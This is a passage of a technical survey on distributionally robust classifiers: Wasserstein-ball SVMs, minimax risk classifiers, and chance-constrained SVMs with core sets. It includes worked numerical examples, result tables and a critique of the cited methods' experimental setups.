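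The worst distributions, however, are not realistic. With 100 points and ρ = 0.01, one such distribution moves a hundredth of a single point's probability by a distance of 100. If the features are pixels with values between 0 and 1, no possible input is that far away, and the formula can overstate the risk. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues can restrict the ball to distributions over possible inputs, which usually requires solving a larger convex problem. They also consider it counterintuitive that ordinary regularization implicitly treats labels as certain. If changing a label counts as a finite distance, the ball also includes distributions in which some examples have the wrong label.

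The radius is hard to choose on statistical grounds. If the ball must contain the true distribution with a fixed confidence, ρ can shrink no faster than N^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of features. With 20 features, halving the radius takes about two million times as much data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result by Blanchet and others that a radius of order 1/√N is asymptotically optimal, although such a ball is too small to reliably contain the true distribution. They also prove bounds on future losses that shrink at a rate of about 1/√N when the weights are bounded.

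### Average and pointwise movement

A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ limits the average distance the data move to ρ, while a norm-bounded adversary can move every input by up to r. If ρ = r, the ball contains every training set the adversary can produce, because moving each point by at most r keeps the average at or below r. The ball also allows some points to move much farther than r while others stay still.

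The table compares the two for a radius of 0.1. All points start on the correct side, and ‖w‖ = 1, so a point's score is its distance from the boundary.

| Distance from the boundary | Error, every point moves up to 0.1 | Error, average movement up to 0.1 | Hinge loss, every point | Hinge loss, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 0% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All at 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
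| Half at 0.05, half at 2 | 50% | 53.75% | 0.525 | 0.575 |

In the first two rows the hinge losses are equal, but the errors are very different. When only the average movement is limited, the adversary can leave most points in place and use all the allowed movement to push a few across the boundary. The hinge losses differ only when some points lie beyond the edge of the strip. The pointwise adversary cannot use its full radius to increase the loss at those points, whereas the Wasserstein formula always adds the full penalty.

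A limit on the average change to the inputs suits general differences between training and test data, where a few inputs may change a lot. A separate limit for each input is more realistic against spammers or malware authors, who each alter their own messages or files. Training a classifier with a Wasserstein ball still puts an upper bound on its pointwise adversarial hinge loss on the training data, but the bound may be loose.

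Ho-Nguyen and Wright, in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, studied the error rate instead of the hinge loss. The adversary causes the most errors by moving the points closest to the boundary first. The worst error rate is therefore at most ε if moving the closest fraction ε of the points across the boundary requires a Wasserstein distance of at least ρ. With ε = 1/N, only the closest point matters, and the hyperplane that meets this condition for the largest ρ is that of the hard-margin SVM.

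For a linear classifier, minimizing the worst error rate is equivalent to minimizing

ρ‖w‖_* + (1/N) Σ min(1, max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))).

This is the Wasserstein objective for the SVM with each point's loss capped at 1. If a point has a score s between 0 and 1, its capped loss is 1 − s. Moving it across the boundary takes a distance of at least s/‖w‖_*, which adds at least s to the penalty. The capped loss and the added penalty therefore sum to at least 1, the loss for one error. Choosing the best scale for w makes this bound exact, and the bound then equals the error in the third column in all three rows of the table.

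The capped loss is an unshifted version of the ramp loss that Bao and colleagues later compared with the hinge loss. The cap keeps a badly misclassified point from dominating training but makes the problem non-convex. Standard descent methods nevertheless seemed to find the global minimum in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments.

Problems with chance constraints over Wasserstein balls are also difficult to solve. According to Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, Lee and Mehrotra's version has infinitely many constraints, and an algorithm finds an approximate solution by adding them gradually. Ma and Wang's model, which uses squared distances, requires solving a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

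### Minimax risk classifiers

Like the MPM, the minimax risk classifier aims to minimize the worst-case error itself. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez proposed an early version in *Supervised classification via minimax probabilistic transformations* (2019) and gave the method its present name in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (2020). The user chooses the features Φ(x, y), which are functions of the input and its label, and their averages define the ambiguity set. The allowed margin around each training average shrinks like 1/√N.

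Unlike the MPM, a minimax risk classifier can use any functions and any rule, including one that chooses labels at random with stated probabilities. The best rule still depends on the input only through a weighted sum of the chosen functions. A linear program finds the weights, and its optimal value is an upper bound on the error. A second linear program gives a lower bound.

Suppose the only information about a patient is the result of a medical test, and Φ records which of the four combinations of test result and true condition occurs. In the training data, 30% of patients are ill and test positive, 10% are ill and test negative, 5% are healthy and test positive, and 55% are healthy and test negative. A classifier that follows the test result therefore misclassifies 15% of these patients. The next table gives the bounds on this classifier's true error, using the 95% confidence margins from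 the 2019 paper.

| Training examples | Margin on each share | Lower bound on the error | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.9 points | 0% | 46.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 11.8% | 18.2% |

Mazuelas and colleagues acknowledge that these margins can be too pessimistic and suggest resampling or the central limit theorem to obtain tighter ones. In this example, more data cannot bring the upper bound below 15%, because the classifier uses only the test result. In general, the upper bound approaches the lowest possible error only if some combination of the chosen functions describes the best rule well.

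With two classes, the linear program has three constraints for every possible combination of function values. The medical example has only two possible test results, but there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 28 by 28 greyscale images. When there are too many constraints, Mazuelas and colleagues suggest including only those for the training inputs. Leaving out constraints can make the calculated upper bound too low, so it is no longer guaranteed to hold.

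They reported that their classifiers were competitive with leading methods on benchmark data. The bounds hold for new data from the same distribution, but not if an attack moves the averages outside their margins, for instance by making many ill patients test negative.

### One constraint for each class

Peng, Canessa and Allen-Zhao (2021) used one chance constraint per class instead of one per point, and replaced the unknown distribution of each class with its training sample. At most a share ε of the training points in each class may violate the margin, and these points do not affect the objective. This limits the influence of mislabelled examples, whereas in the soft-margin SVM a point on the wrong side of the boundary can need a very large slack. However, choosing which points to ignore makes the problem a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per training point.

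Li, Bao and Xing (2025), in *Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets*, instead used an ambiguity set for each class that allows for errors in the estimated mean and covariance. On its own, this set was too large. In a two-dimensional example with means 2.83 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, training returned a w of almost zero. The Chebyshev bound predicts this result. At ε = 0.05, w is zero unless the means are more than 8.7 standard deviations apart, and at the example's distance of 2.83, it is zero unless ε is above one third.

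Li and colleagues therefore added a core set for each class, a small ellipsoid centred at the class mean or somewhat closer to the other class. They required the average distance between a random member of the class and its core set to be at most 1/θ. In the example, θ was 400, which limited the average distance to 0.0025, and each core set contained only 10% of its class's training points. For a Gaussian class with a core set of this size around its mean, the true average is about 0.8. The ambiguity set therefore excludes the distribution that generated the data, and the 5% guarantee does not apply to that distribution.

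By Markov's inequality, a point drawn from a distribution that meets this limit has at most a 5% probability of lying more than 0.05 from the core set. The chance constraint therefore holds whenever the core set is at least 0.05 beyond the edge of the strip. In this example, the method does little more than separate two small ellipsoids with a wide margin. That may be a good way to find a boundary, but the accuracy depends on where the user puts the ellipsoids, and moving them closer to the boundary improved it.

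The table shows results on four real data sets, averaged over 20 repetitions with 20% of the data used for training. The method with one constraint per point uses known means and covariances.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Ordinary SVM | One constraint per point | One constraint per class, with core sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 94.2%, 0.9 s | 95.4%, 3.1 s | 95.8%, 0.8 s |
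| Balance scale | 576 | 4 | 94.8%, 0.8 s | 95.1%, 2.6 s | 95.2%, 0.8 s |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 83.2%, 0.7 s | 82.3%, 2.3 s | 85.0%, 8.0 s |
| Cod-RNA | 59,535 | 8 | 92.9%, 23.9 s | Not tested | 93.5%, 0.9 s |

The solution time hardly depends on the number of examples, but it grows quickly with the number of features because the problem is a semidefinite program. On artificial data it rose from 1 second with 10 features to 32 seconds with 50. Keeping only the main directions of variation in each class shortens it. With half of them, the time on Ionosphere fell to 0.95 seconds and the accuracy was 85.3%. On a mushroom data set with 112 features, this version took 40 seconds and the ordinary SVM took 26, both with an accuracy of 99.9%.

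The setup of the accuracy comparison favours the new method. All the models used C = 16, so the ordinary SVM was not tuned, while Li and colleagues chose the position and size of the core sets separately for each case. The artificial data also suit a method based on moments. Both classes are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so the best boundary depends only on the means. With 10 features, the best possible accuracy is 92.1%. The new method reached 92.2% on the test samples, and the ordinary SVM reached 90.5%.

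Li and colleagues took the small variation in accuracy between repetitions as evidence of robustness. This consistency shows that the classifier depends little on which examples it is trained on, but they did not test the classifier on inputs changed by an adversary.
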